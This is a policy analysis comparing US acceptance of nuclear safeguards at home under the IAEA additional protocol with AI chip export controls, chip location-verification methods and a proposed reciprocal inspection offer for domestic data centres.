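In the 1990s the United States again volunteered for rules that it wanted other countries to accept. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret nuclear weapons programme. For years the IAEA had checked declared material in one building at an Iraqi site while Iraqis enriched uranium in a nearby building that inspectors had no right to enter, according to Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation in the negotiations that followed. His statement is printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004).

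The agency first looked for stronger powers in its existing agreements. It concluded that it could take environmental samples at declared plants, use information from third parties and demand the design of a new plant before construction. It could also request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but its Board wanted to keep these for exceptional cases. When the agency asked for one in North Korea in 1993, governments failed to back it firmly.

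In June 1996 a committee of about 60 countries began negotiating new powers for the IAEA, and the agency's Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more about its nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places. According to Wulf, the main opposition to strong terms came from Germany, Japan, Canada, Belgium and Spain. They argued that the United States had little credibility asking for rules that would not apply to it, and that it should follow Johnson's example. They also feared that their industries would become less competitive, and doubted that their parliaments would accept an agreement that exempted the United States.

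President Clinton then promised that the United States would accept every provision of the final text, except where national security was directly involved. Wulf says the promise "broke the logjam" and that without it the protocol would have been weaker or might not have existed.

This is better evidence of influence than the 1960s record provides for most countries, because several governments demanded American participation and the talks moved quickly once they got it. However, Wulf was urging the Senate to approve an agreement he had negotiated himself, so he was not a neutral witness.

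### Ten years from signature to entry into force

Most of the dates below come from GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the audit office of Congress.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June 1998 | The United States and the IAEA sign the American protocol |
| 9 May 2002 | President Bush sends it to the Senate |
| 31 March 2004 | The Senate gives its consent |
| 18 December 2006 | The implementing act becomes law |
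| 4 February 2008 | Bush orders government departments to carry it out |
| 30 December 2008 | Bush signs the instrument of ratification |
| 6 January 2009 | The protocol takes effect |
| 3 July 2009 | The United States sends its first declaration |

One cause of the delay was that the Commerce Department had no authority to make workshops, universities and mines report or to give inspectors access to them. The protocol covers these places as well as nuclear plants, so Congress had to pass a law before the department could issue its rules. Political opposition does not explain the delay, since the Senate committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to none.

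The government also had to work out which secrets inspectors might see. The Defense and Energy departments carried out ten "vulnerability assessments" of sensitive sites in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 the assumptions behind them were out of date and the work had to start again. The Senate then required the president to certify, before ratifying, that the assessments, rules and security training would be ready within 180 days. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) suggests that preparing the national laboratories may account for much of the wait. These preparations explain the years after 2002 better than the nearly four years that passed before the Senate received the text.

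### What the United States declares and what inspectors may visit

The American protocol, which the IAEA publishes as INFCIRC/288/Add.1, covers activities that the 1977 agreement does not. A company that makes centrifuge parts must report them even if it never handles uranium, and a laboratory must report certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle. The government also declares uranium mines, the buildings at nuclear sites, exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

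These duties apply to every organisation that does the listed work, whereas under the 1977 agreement a plant has no duties until the agency selects it. The protocol therefore spreads the paperwork much more evenly between American firms and their foreign competitors. The burden seems light. When the Commerce Department asked industry for comments in 2002, it received two responses, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, said it expected no real burden.

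Inspectors may follow up a declaration with a visit, called "complementary access". The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, which closes the gap that Iraq exploited. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors will not regularly visit most declared places.

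The agency can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared. A state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in some other way. In the United States, inspectors may visit undeclared places only as the government agrees, according to the Commerce Department's rules in the eCFR's *Complementary access*.

### How the United States protects its secrets

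The exclusion clause in the 1977 agreement keeps whole plants off a list. The protocol's national security exclusion is more flexible, because the government can also use it to withhold a single activity or piece of information, either when it writes the declaration or when inspectors ask to visit. The IAEA cannot challenge the decision or demand an explanation. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, told senators that the United States could deny access "anytime, anyplace". The Defense Department planned to exclude all its facilities.

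The senators asked the administration what "direct national security significance" meant. The published report replaces the answer with "deleted". In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, had already told the agency that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its rights and would refuse environmental sampling at any current or former weapons production site.

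Managed access lets inspectors in but limits what they see. At a laboratory that does both civilian and military work, staff might cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers or allow only one inspector into a room. Every state with a full protocol may use managed access for safety reasons, to protect commercial secrets or to hide information that could help someone build a bomb. The United States may also use it to protect national security. An American manufacturer without defence work therefore has the same right to hide its trade secrets as a German one.

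The US government decided to declare an activity only if it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. It reasoned that refusing a visit to a declared place would undermine its efforts to persuade other states. This policy makes embarrassing refusals less likely, but the IAEA cannot know how much the declaration leaves out.

Wulf also warned that the United States would set a precedent whenever it relied on a provision that also appears in other countries' protocols. Before limiting a visit on commercial grounds, he argued, American officials should ask whether they would want Iran to have the same right. This gives the United States a reason to interpret the shared provisions in the inspectors' favor. The warning does not apply to the national security exclusion, which non-nuclear-weapon states do not have.

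### Entering private premises

Under the implementing act, an official must seek the owner's consent before inspectors enter a private building. The owner may withhold it "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code's *Complementary Access*. The government may then ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant, normally without the owner taking part in the hearing.

Getting a warrant could take longer than the two hours' notice that the protocol sometimes allows. In these cases the government may enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, permits. The act thus leaves the courts to decide how far the government can keep its promise to the IAEA if an owner resists. The problem should seldom arise, since two hours' notice applies only when inspectors are already on the site for other work.

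American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times, and the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The government was already screening inspectors before the protocol took effect, and it told the Senate that it had rejected about ten in the previous decade.

### The first declaration and the expected visits

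The 266-page draft of the first declaration described civilian nuclear work at sites including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge. It identified the building and vault at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee that held highly enriched uranium. The State Department had earlier estimated that about 1,775 locations might be subject to the protocol, including some 1,000 abandoned uranium mines.

The Government Printing Office mistakenly posted the draft on its website on 7 May 2009, before the IAEA received the final version, and newspapers reported the error in early June. Officials from three departments and agencies told GAO that the release did not appear to have harmed national security. They had not assessed the damage separately because they had screened the document beforehand and most of the information was already public. The episode suggests that the screening worked, but it also shows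 that secrets can leak through a government's own offices as well as through foreign inspectors.

The available figures for visits to American sites are forecasts. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office assumed that inspectors would add one commercial site to each of their twelve trips a year to the United States. At that rate, they would need about 65 years to visit each of the roughly 775 locations other than abandoned mines once. The administration expected "very few" visits a year, and the agency made 86 such visits worldwide in 2002. Wulf thought the agency had little reason to search for undeclared nuclear work in the United States, since the country openly had some.

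The budget office put the cost of the twelve visits at about $240,000 a year. It expected American government agencies to spend $10 million to $15 million a year on the protocol, roughly 40 to 60 times as much, mostly to protect military and commercial secrets in case inspectors came.

### Whether the American example brought in other states

The American government gave the same reason for the protocol as for Johnson's offer, which was to show other countries that joining would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It told the Senate that Germany and Japan had relied on Clinton's promise when they asked their parliaments to approve their own protocols. This claim was more specific than those officials usually made about the first offer, but the government cited no parliamentary debates to support it.

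If the claim is right, the American promise mattered more than its fulfilment. Japan's protocol was in force by early 2004, and those of Germany, Belgium, Spain and the other members of the European Union took effect on 30 April 2004, nearly five years before the American one. West Germany and Japan had also joined the NPT before the United States carried out Johnson's offer.

By 26 March 2004, 39 protocols were in force and 81 states had signed one. Uribe and colleagues count 86 non-nuclear-weapon states with the full model protocol in mid-2009. Adding the five nuclear-weapon states brings the total to 91. By 2018 the total was 133, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*. About ten states a year therefore brought protocols into force between March 2004 and mid-2009, and about five a year from then until 2018.

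The period before this slowdown includes the fifteen members of the European Union, nearly all of which had finished their own procedures before the Senate voted. Fewer states were also left to join after 2009. Among the 181 states that had safeguards agreements in 2018, excluding those fifteen, about 6 or 7 per cent of those yet to join did so in an average year, both before and after mid-2009. The slowdown therefore does not mean that ratification put states off.

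The Nuclear Energy Institute had predicted faster growth. It told the Senate that other countries did not want obligations to the IAEA that the United States lacked, and that ratification would remove this obstacle. If many governments had been holding back for this reason, the rate should have risen after 2009. The remaining states may have been harder to persuade, and the American example may have kept the rate from falling, but the totals do not show this.

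Other pressures also make the effect of the American example hard to isolate. American embassies lobbied for the protocol, the IAEA held regional seminars, and the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iran and Libya strengthened the case for wider inspections. In February 2004 Bush proposed that only states that had signed a protocol should be able to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes, which would have given states a more direct incentive to sign than the American example did. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, believed that the example had influenced some states but conceded that "one can never prove these things".

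The other nuclear-weapon states did not match the American terms. Britain and France mostly limited their declarations to work involving non-nuclear-weapon states, and Russia and China left out visits by inspectors. Their four protocols were all in force before the American one.

Brazil had a different objection. An American official raised the protocol there in May 2003, but Brazil's national defence strategy of December 2008 ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. Brazil had made a similar complaint about the original treaty forty years earlier. The American protocol took effect a few weeks after Brazil published the strategy, but it did nothing to meet Brazil's condition because it contained no new disarmament obligations. Senator Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had assured his colleagues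 of this in 2004.

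## What chip-exporting states require of buyers and accept at home

The United States twice promised to accept nuclear checks at home that it wanted other countries to accept. It has made no such promise about AI chips. Its export rules apply to chips abroad, as would the main chip-tracking bill in Congress.

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies train and run AI models in data centres that hold thousands of these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones, which are called graphics processing units (GPUs).

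A few countries dominate the chip supply because only a handful of companies can do each step of production. American firms lead in design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment chip factories use. The Netherlands and Japan require export licences for some of that equipment. The United States goes further and claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so a Malaysian company may need American permission to receive a chip made in Taiwan.

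### Conditions on foreign buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence and who gets one. After a sale, its officers may carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. They need the host government's cooperation. To encourage it, BIS announced a policy in October 2022 under which a foreign company can lose access to American goods if its government delays a check for too long.

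Large sales can carry extra conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

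The rule also covers remote use. A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that such rentals were not exports, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

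Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres already serving them have 90 days to get one. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

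On 30 November Nvidia added a condition of its own. It will require "neoclouds" (newer companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after shipment.

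### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Congress wants more checks because smuggling has continued despite the licences. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

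A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports or transfers "to or within a foreign country". The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

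The burden on buyers would depend heavily on which mechanism the department chose. The options include inspections, signals that report a chip's location and simple statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signed statement would be easy for a buyer to provide but would prove little. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. The criticism is fair because an operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it.

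The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two related bills to their version, and Rehman expected a final text in December. A July news report on the *Tech* (2026) page of Senator Banks's office names the two related bills as the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

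None of these measures would require the operator of a data centre in the United States to prove where its chips are. The table shows who bears each of the main duties.

| Measure | Foreign company abroad | American company abroad | Data centre in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips in the five named countries | Yes | No, if the seller reports the transaction | No |
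| Licence for chips used to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Nvidia's location software | Yes, for neoclouds | No | No |
| Chip Security Act, if it becomes law | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is surprising because BIS writes that the licence applies to exports and to "overseas data centers", so an American data centre that rents the same computing to the same Chinese company appears to need no licence under this provision. There may be good reasons for the difference, since American authorities can search a data centre and question its owner much more easily in Texas than in Malaysia. But a Malaysian competitor could fairly point out that the Chinese customer gets the same computing either way.

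The Chip Security Act has a similar gap. It would require security mechanisms only on chips going abroad, so a chip sold to an American buyer would not need one. If that buyer later smuggled the chip out of the country, regulators might have no way to locate it, unless the manufacturer had put the mechanism in all its chips.

### China's proposed export controls

China may soon impose conditions too. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but it does not cover access to them through websites or apps, or technology that is already public. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers in the meantime.

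Besides software, the draft covers techniques for designing AI chips with stacked components, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

As reported, the draft relies on bans and licences, with no inspections of foreign users. It would simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, much as the American rule lets American companies avoid the new licences in Malaysia.

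### Ways to check where a chip is

The most direct method is for an inspector to visit the data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with a list of what should be there, or to test a random sample if there are too many to read. Reactor fuel assemblies can be checked the same way. But visits take staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* stresses that BIS has very few.

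Remote video is cheaper. An operator shows the equipment to an inspector over a video link and reads out the numbers. But the operator holds the camera, so the inspector has to trust the operator about where the room is and what is off camera.

The third method times a chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light, or about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

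Suppose a chip responds to a server in Singapore in five milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal can travel at most 750 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip must be within that distance. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. The actual limit is tighter, since light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Servers in several places can narrow down the location further.

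A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. A chip that is switched off does not reply at all. Timing can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can only raise suspicion that the chip is somewhere else. Even the confirmation depends on the key staying secret, and a smuggler has good reason to attack it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found that timing checks seemed feasible and relatively cheap to add through software alone. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that regulators could introduce within about a year.

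The fullest comparison is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It prefers timing, with inspections to follow up leads, over video, inventory software or having owners send in chips for examination. The costs would be manageable but not trivial. CSET warns that the shortcomings have had too little attention, and it expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, not to stop smuggling. This seems a reasonable standard, because BIS has no reliable way to follow a chip after export, and even a rough list of suspicious sites would help it decide where to send its few inspectors.

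A more basic limit is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because a customer on another continent can use it remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. Location checks alone would therefore do little to enforce the new rule on remote access. Nuclear safeguards have less of this problem, because plutonium cannot be used in a bomb while it is still in the storage pond.

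### Objections and their counterparts in 1967

Commercial disadvantage is the complaint of 1967 that applies most directly to chip exports. If a Malaysian and an American cloud company build neighbouring data centres in Malaysia, only the Malaysian company needs a licence for its chips. If the Malaysian company is a neocloud, it must also run Nvidia's location software. This inequality is in one way sharper than the one West Germany faced, because the new rule treats companies within the same country differently, while IAEA inspectors would visit a plant on German soil whoever owned it.

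The direct cost of the checks is probably a weaker complaint, as it was at Exxon's fuel factory. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes Nvidia's software as free. A cloud company is more likely to lose money waiting for a licence while its American competitor is already installing chips.

Worries that checks will expose secrets have grown stronger. West Germany could reject a Soviet inspector, but today the supplier or its government runs the checks. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify that party, so a foreign government might see little difference from checks run by the US government.

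China's government has gone further and questioned the security of the chips themselves. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden ways to gain access, in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. It also argued against adding backdoors or "kill switches", which could disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit them.

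China has an obvious interest in steering its companies towards Chinese chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the American decision to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, does not appear to have changed China's drive to make its own. Buyers still have some reason for suspicion, because checking a chip's location by timing requires a component that responds to an outside server, and a customer may find it hard to confirm that the component does nothing else. A supplier could offer location reporting without the power to shut the chip down, but it would need to convince buyers that it had left that power out.

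This fear of hidden control has no real counterpart in the 1967 complaint. The IAEA could use a camera to record a spent-fuel pond, but not to turn off a German reactor.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Two European commissioners objected that it restricted sales to some members of the European Union and not others. Italy had similarly worried in 1967 that nuclear investment would move to France. After protests from allies and industry, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS withdrew it in November 2026, in the same document that imposed the new licences on five countries.

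Buyers can also object on grounds of sovereignty. Under the new rule, a Malaysian data centre may need American permission to serve a Chinese customer even though both companies and the chips are outside the United States. States without nuclear weapons made a related complaint about intrusion in the 1960s, but they were negotiating a treaty and could refuse to sign it. The five countries can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. Their main alternative is to buy chips elsewhere, but few suppliers can match Nvidia.

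Manufacturers' objections are harder to compare with the complaint of 1967, which came from the states that inspectors would visit rather than the companies supplying them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. His account alone is not strong evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

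Nvidia's announcement on 30 November is better evidence, because a company is unlikely to require software it thought wouldn't work. But a tool that helps honest customers document where their chips are may fail against a customer who is trying to cheat. When Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, it would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The association's doubts about feasibility may therefore still hold for the harder task of monitoring customers who cheat.

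Nvidia also fears losing sales, particularly to Chinese rivals, if customers come to distrust American chips or tire of the conditions attached to them. This was less of a problem for American reactor makers, because a German utility could not escape safeguards by buying its reactor from someone else. But a cloud company can avoid Nvidia's software and the American licence by buying Chinese chips.

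Article IV of the NPT also promised the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology to states that accepted safeguards. Chip-exporting states make no comparable promise to buyers, and they can still refuse a licence to a buyer that agrees to every check.

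## What a reciprocal offer on AI chips would contain and could achieve

An exporting state could answer the complaint about one-sided checks as Johnson did, by promising to accept the same checks at home that it requires of buyers abroad. No government or research group seems to have proposed this for AI chips. Researchers have published many plans for inspecting data centres, but in these plans an exporter admits inspectors because it has joined a new treaty or agency whose other members do the same, whereas Johnson's promise covered only his own country. The offer below adapts the terms of the 1977 nuclear agreement to chips.

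### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

Most published plans start with a new agency modelled on the IAEA. According to Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), these plans generally describe a body that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a plan by Robinson for the United Nations to convene such an agency by 2028, beginning with talks between the United States and China.

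*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives one of the fullest designs. An International AI Agency would grow out of existing government institutes that test AI models. It would first check whether companies had published what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and inspect data centres only in its fifth and last phase. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. Exporters would have to follow the same rules, so their own data centres would also face checks. This is closer to the universal inspection that the Soviet Union rejected in the 1960s than to Johnson's offer. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and thinks the agency would probably leave out China.

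Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and mentions voluntary offer agreements only in a list. The measure in the study closest to a voluntary offer is voluntary reporting by AI companies, which Krawec considers moderately feasible. Krawec rates full inventories of data-centre hardware as much less feasible because they need a central body with the power to demand them. A reciprocal offer would partly avoid this problem, since a government can demand inventories from its own companies under its own laws.

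Critics often say that an IAEA for AI could not enforce its findings. Wasil notes that the IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and that great powers can block action there. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, adds that almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. This criticism matters less for a reciprocal offer, because the offer's main purpose would be to show buyers how burdensome the checks are, not to restrain a state determined to cheat.

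### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to check than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can identify each chip individually, whereas they have to weigh and sample uranium powder. Chips also come from fewer suppliers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, but only one to three at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. And a hidden batch of chips loses much of its value within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for generations.

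The main difficulty is that "computations do not leave physical traces", as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) put it in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of uranium, and a level far above what a reactor needs suggests a military purpose. But the same chips can train a medical model one week and help to build a cyberweapon the next, with no visible record of the change.

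Counting chips is therefore much easier than checking their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also classes physical inspection as usable now. Meters built into chips to record how much computing they do would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

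Inspectors also need to know how often to return. The IAEA sets its schedule by how long a state would need to make a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can predict improvements in AI well enough to set a schedule that way. The timing of location checks would instead depend on how long an operator would need to remove chips and ship them abroad, which could be days. Visits every few months might reveal a theft but would seldom interrupt one. Border guards are also less likely to catch smuggled chips than nuclear material, because chips give off no radiation.

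An offer limited to counting chips and confirming their location would therefore be feasible with existing methods, and the inspections would be useful in themselves. An American company that ships advanced chips from Texas to China without a licence breaks the law, and a clean inspection in Texas would be evidence that it had not done so. A clean inspection at Exxon's fuel factory, by contrast, ruled out almost nothing, because the United States may lawfully use civilian uranium in weapons. Belfield similarly suggests that domestic chip inspections could help demonstrate compliance with export controls.

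### The terms of the offer

The government would first have to list the country's commercial AI data centres. Nuclear plants were easy to list because civilian plants already needed a federal licence, but data centres don't need a comparable licence. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require all data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity use, and the government would publish the figures. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls the bill unlikely to pass in its current form this session.

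Even that list would be too coarse. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts could run about 18,000 of them. The new American rule on computing for Chinese customers covers data centres that supply them with the equivalent of about 760 H100s, which need only about one megawatt. If the list started at 25 megawatts, many American sites would escape checks that smaller foreign sites faced. A fair offer would use the same threshold at home and abroad, though this would make the list much longer.

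The national security exclusion would be harder to apply to data centres than it was to reactors, because a single data centre may rent chips to a bank, a university and the armed forces. If one defence contract took a whole site off the list, the largest cloud companies could keep many of their sites closed to inspectors. The additional protocol is a better model here than the 1977 agreement, because it lets the government withhold part of a site. The government could exclude a locked hall used for classified work and open the rest. Inspectors who only read serial numbers would not need to know whose software was running.

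The hardest cases would be the data centres that train the most advanced models. A government might declare all of them vital to national security, even though foreign competitors would have the most reason to want those sites treated equally. The old American enrichment plants presented the same problem because they supplied both the weapons programme and commercial customers.

Choosing the sites would be harder because AI has no international inspectorate like the IAEA. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Under bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The study recommends a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty and advises against giving the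 work to the IAEA. It also warns that inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 or more for some senior AI engineers. This pay gap would be a serious problem for checks on how companies use chips, but counting chips does not require AI engineers.

An offer could start before such an organisation existed. The United States and the governments of its main buyers could choose sites by public lottery and agree on a private auditing firm to visit them. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors, although it has no system for doing so yet. Buyers would need a say in appointing the auditors for American sites, because if BIS alone approved them, buyers could object that the United States was choosing its own auditors.

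The promise of identical procedures would carry over most directly. In the inspection that Avellar describes, the company first sends an inventory, a plan of the racks, shipping records and the names of staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph what they find and write a report. They should also confirm that the equipment works. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged an inspection using dummy servers with serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

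Applying the same procedure in the United States would require new records. BIS learns about exported chips from licence applications and export filings, but it receives neither when a company in California sells chips to one in Texas. American operators would have to keep inventories, which is already required of foreign data centres with a standing authorisation to receive American chips. Congress would probably also have to pass a law letting inspectors enter private premises, as it did for the additional protocol.

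The consequences of failing a check would also need to match. A foreign operator that cannot account for its chips may lose access to new ones. If an American operator received only a warning, it would face less risk to its business under the same procedures. The same would apply to any later requirement. For example, Tom's Hardware described draft export rules under which orders of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300-class chips could bring on-site inspections. A reciprocal offer would extend these inspections to American sites of similar size.

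Rotation among firms would need some rethinking, because a few companies own many of the largest data centres. Suppose one company owns 20 of 50 listed sites and inspectors draw three sites at random each year. In any year, that company has about a 79 per cent chance of at least one visit, compared with 6 per cent for a company with a single site. The larger company might call this discrimination, although the burden per site is equal. Inspectors should still make a fresh draw each year, because under fixed turns, like those of the American fuel factories, an operator that had just been inspected would know it was safe for a long time. With three visits a year, a full round of the 50 sites would take about 17 years.

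Operators would probably worry most about their secrets. The layout of a data centre and the number of chips in it are commercially valuable information, and its servers may hold AI models that were very expensive to train. Belfield recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and only randomly chosen chips or racks. There is also a political reason for such caution. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

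Several protections used in nuclear inspections would transfer easily to data centres, including escorts, the host's veto over individual inspectors and the right to keep sensitive drawings on site. Unlike reactors, data centres also need protection against someone copying an AI model onto a storage device. Staff could handle the servers themselves and make inspectors leave their electronics outside. Keeping inspectors away from software would reduce the risk further, which is another reason to limit the offer to counting chips.

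### Fifty sites and three visits a year

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests an arms control treaty as a precedent for inspecting data centres, because the treaty allowed a limited number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware.

Suppose the list has 50 sites and inspectors visit three each year, chosen by a fresh random draw. Each site then has a 47 in 50 chance of not being visited in a given year. The chance that it goes unvisited for five years is (47/50)⁵, or about 73 per cent, so the chance of at least one visit is about 27 per cent. More visits each year would raise that chance.

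| Sites visited each year | Chance for a given site in one year | Chance within five years | Years until the chance passes 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 38 |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 10 | 20% | 67% | 11 |

Three visits a year would do little to deter a single dishonest operator, who would probably go five years without an inspection. They would be much better at revealing widespread cheating. If chips had gone missing from 10 of the 50 sites, inspectors would have about a 50 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year and a 97 per cent chance within five years.

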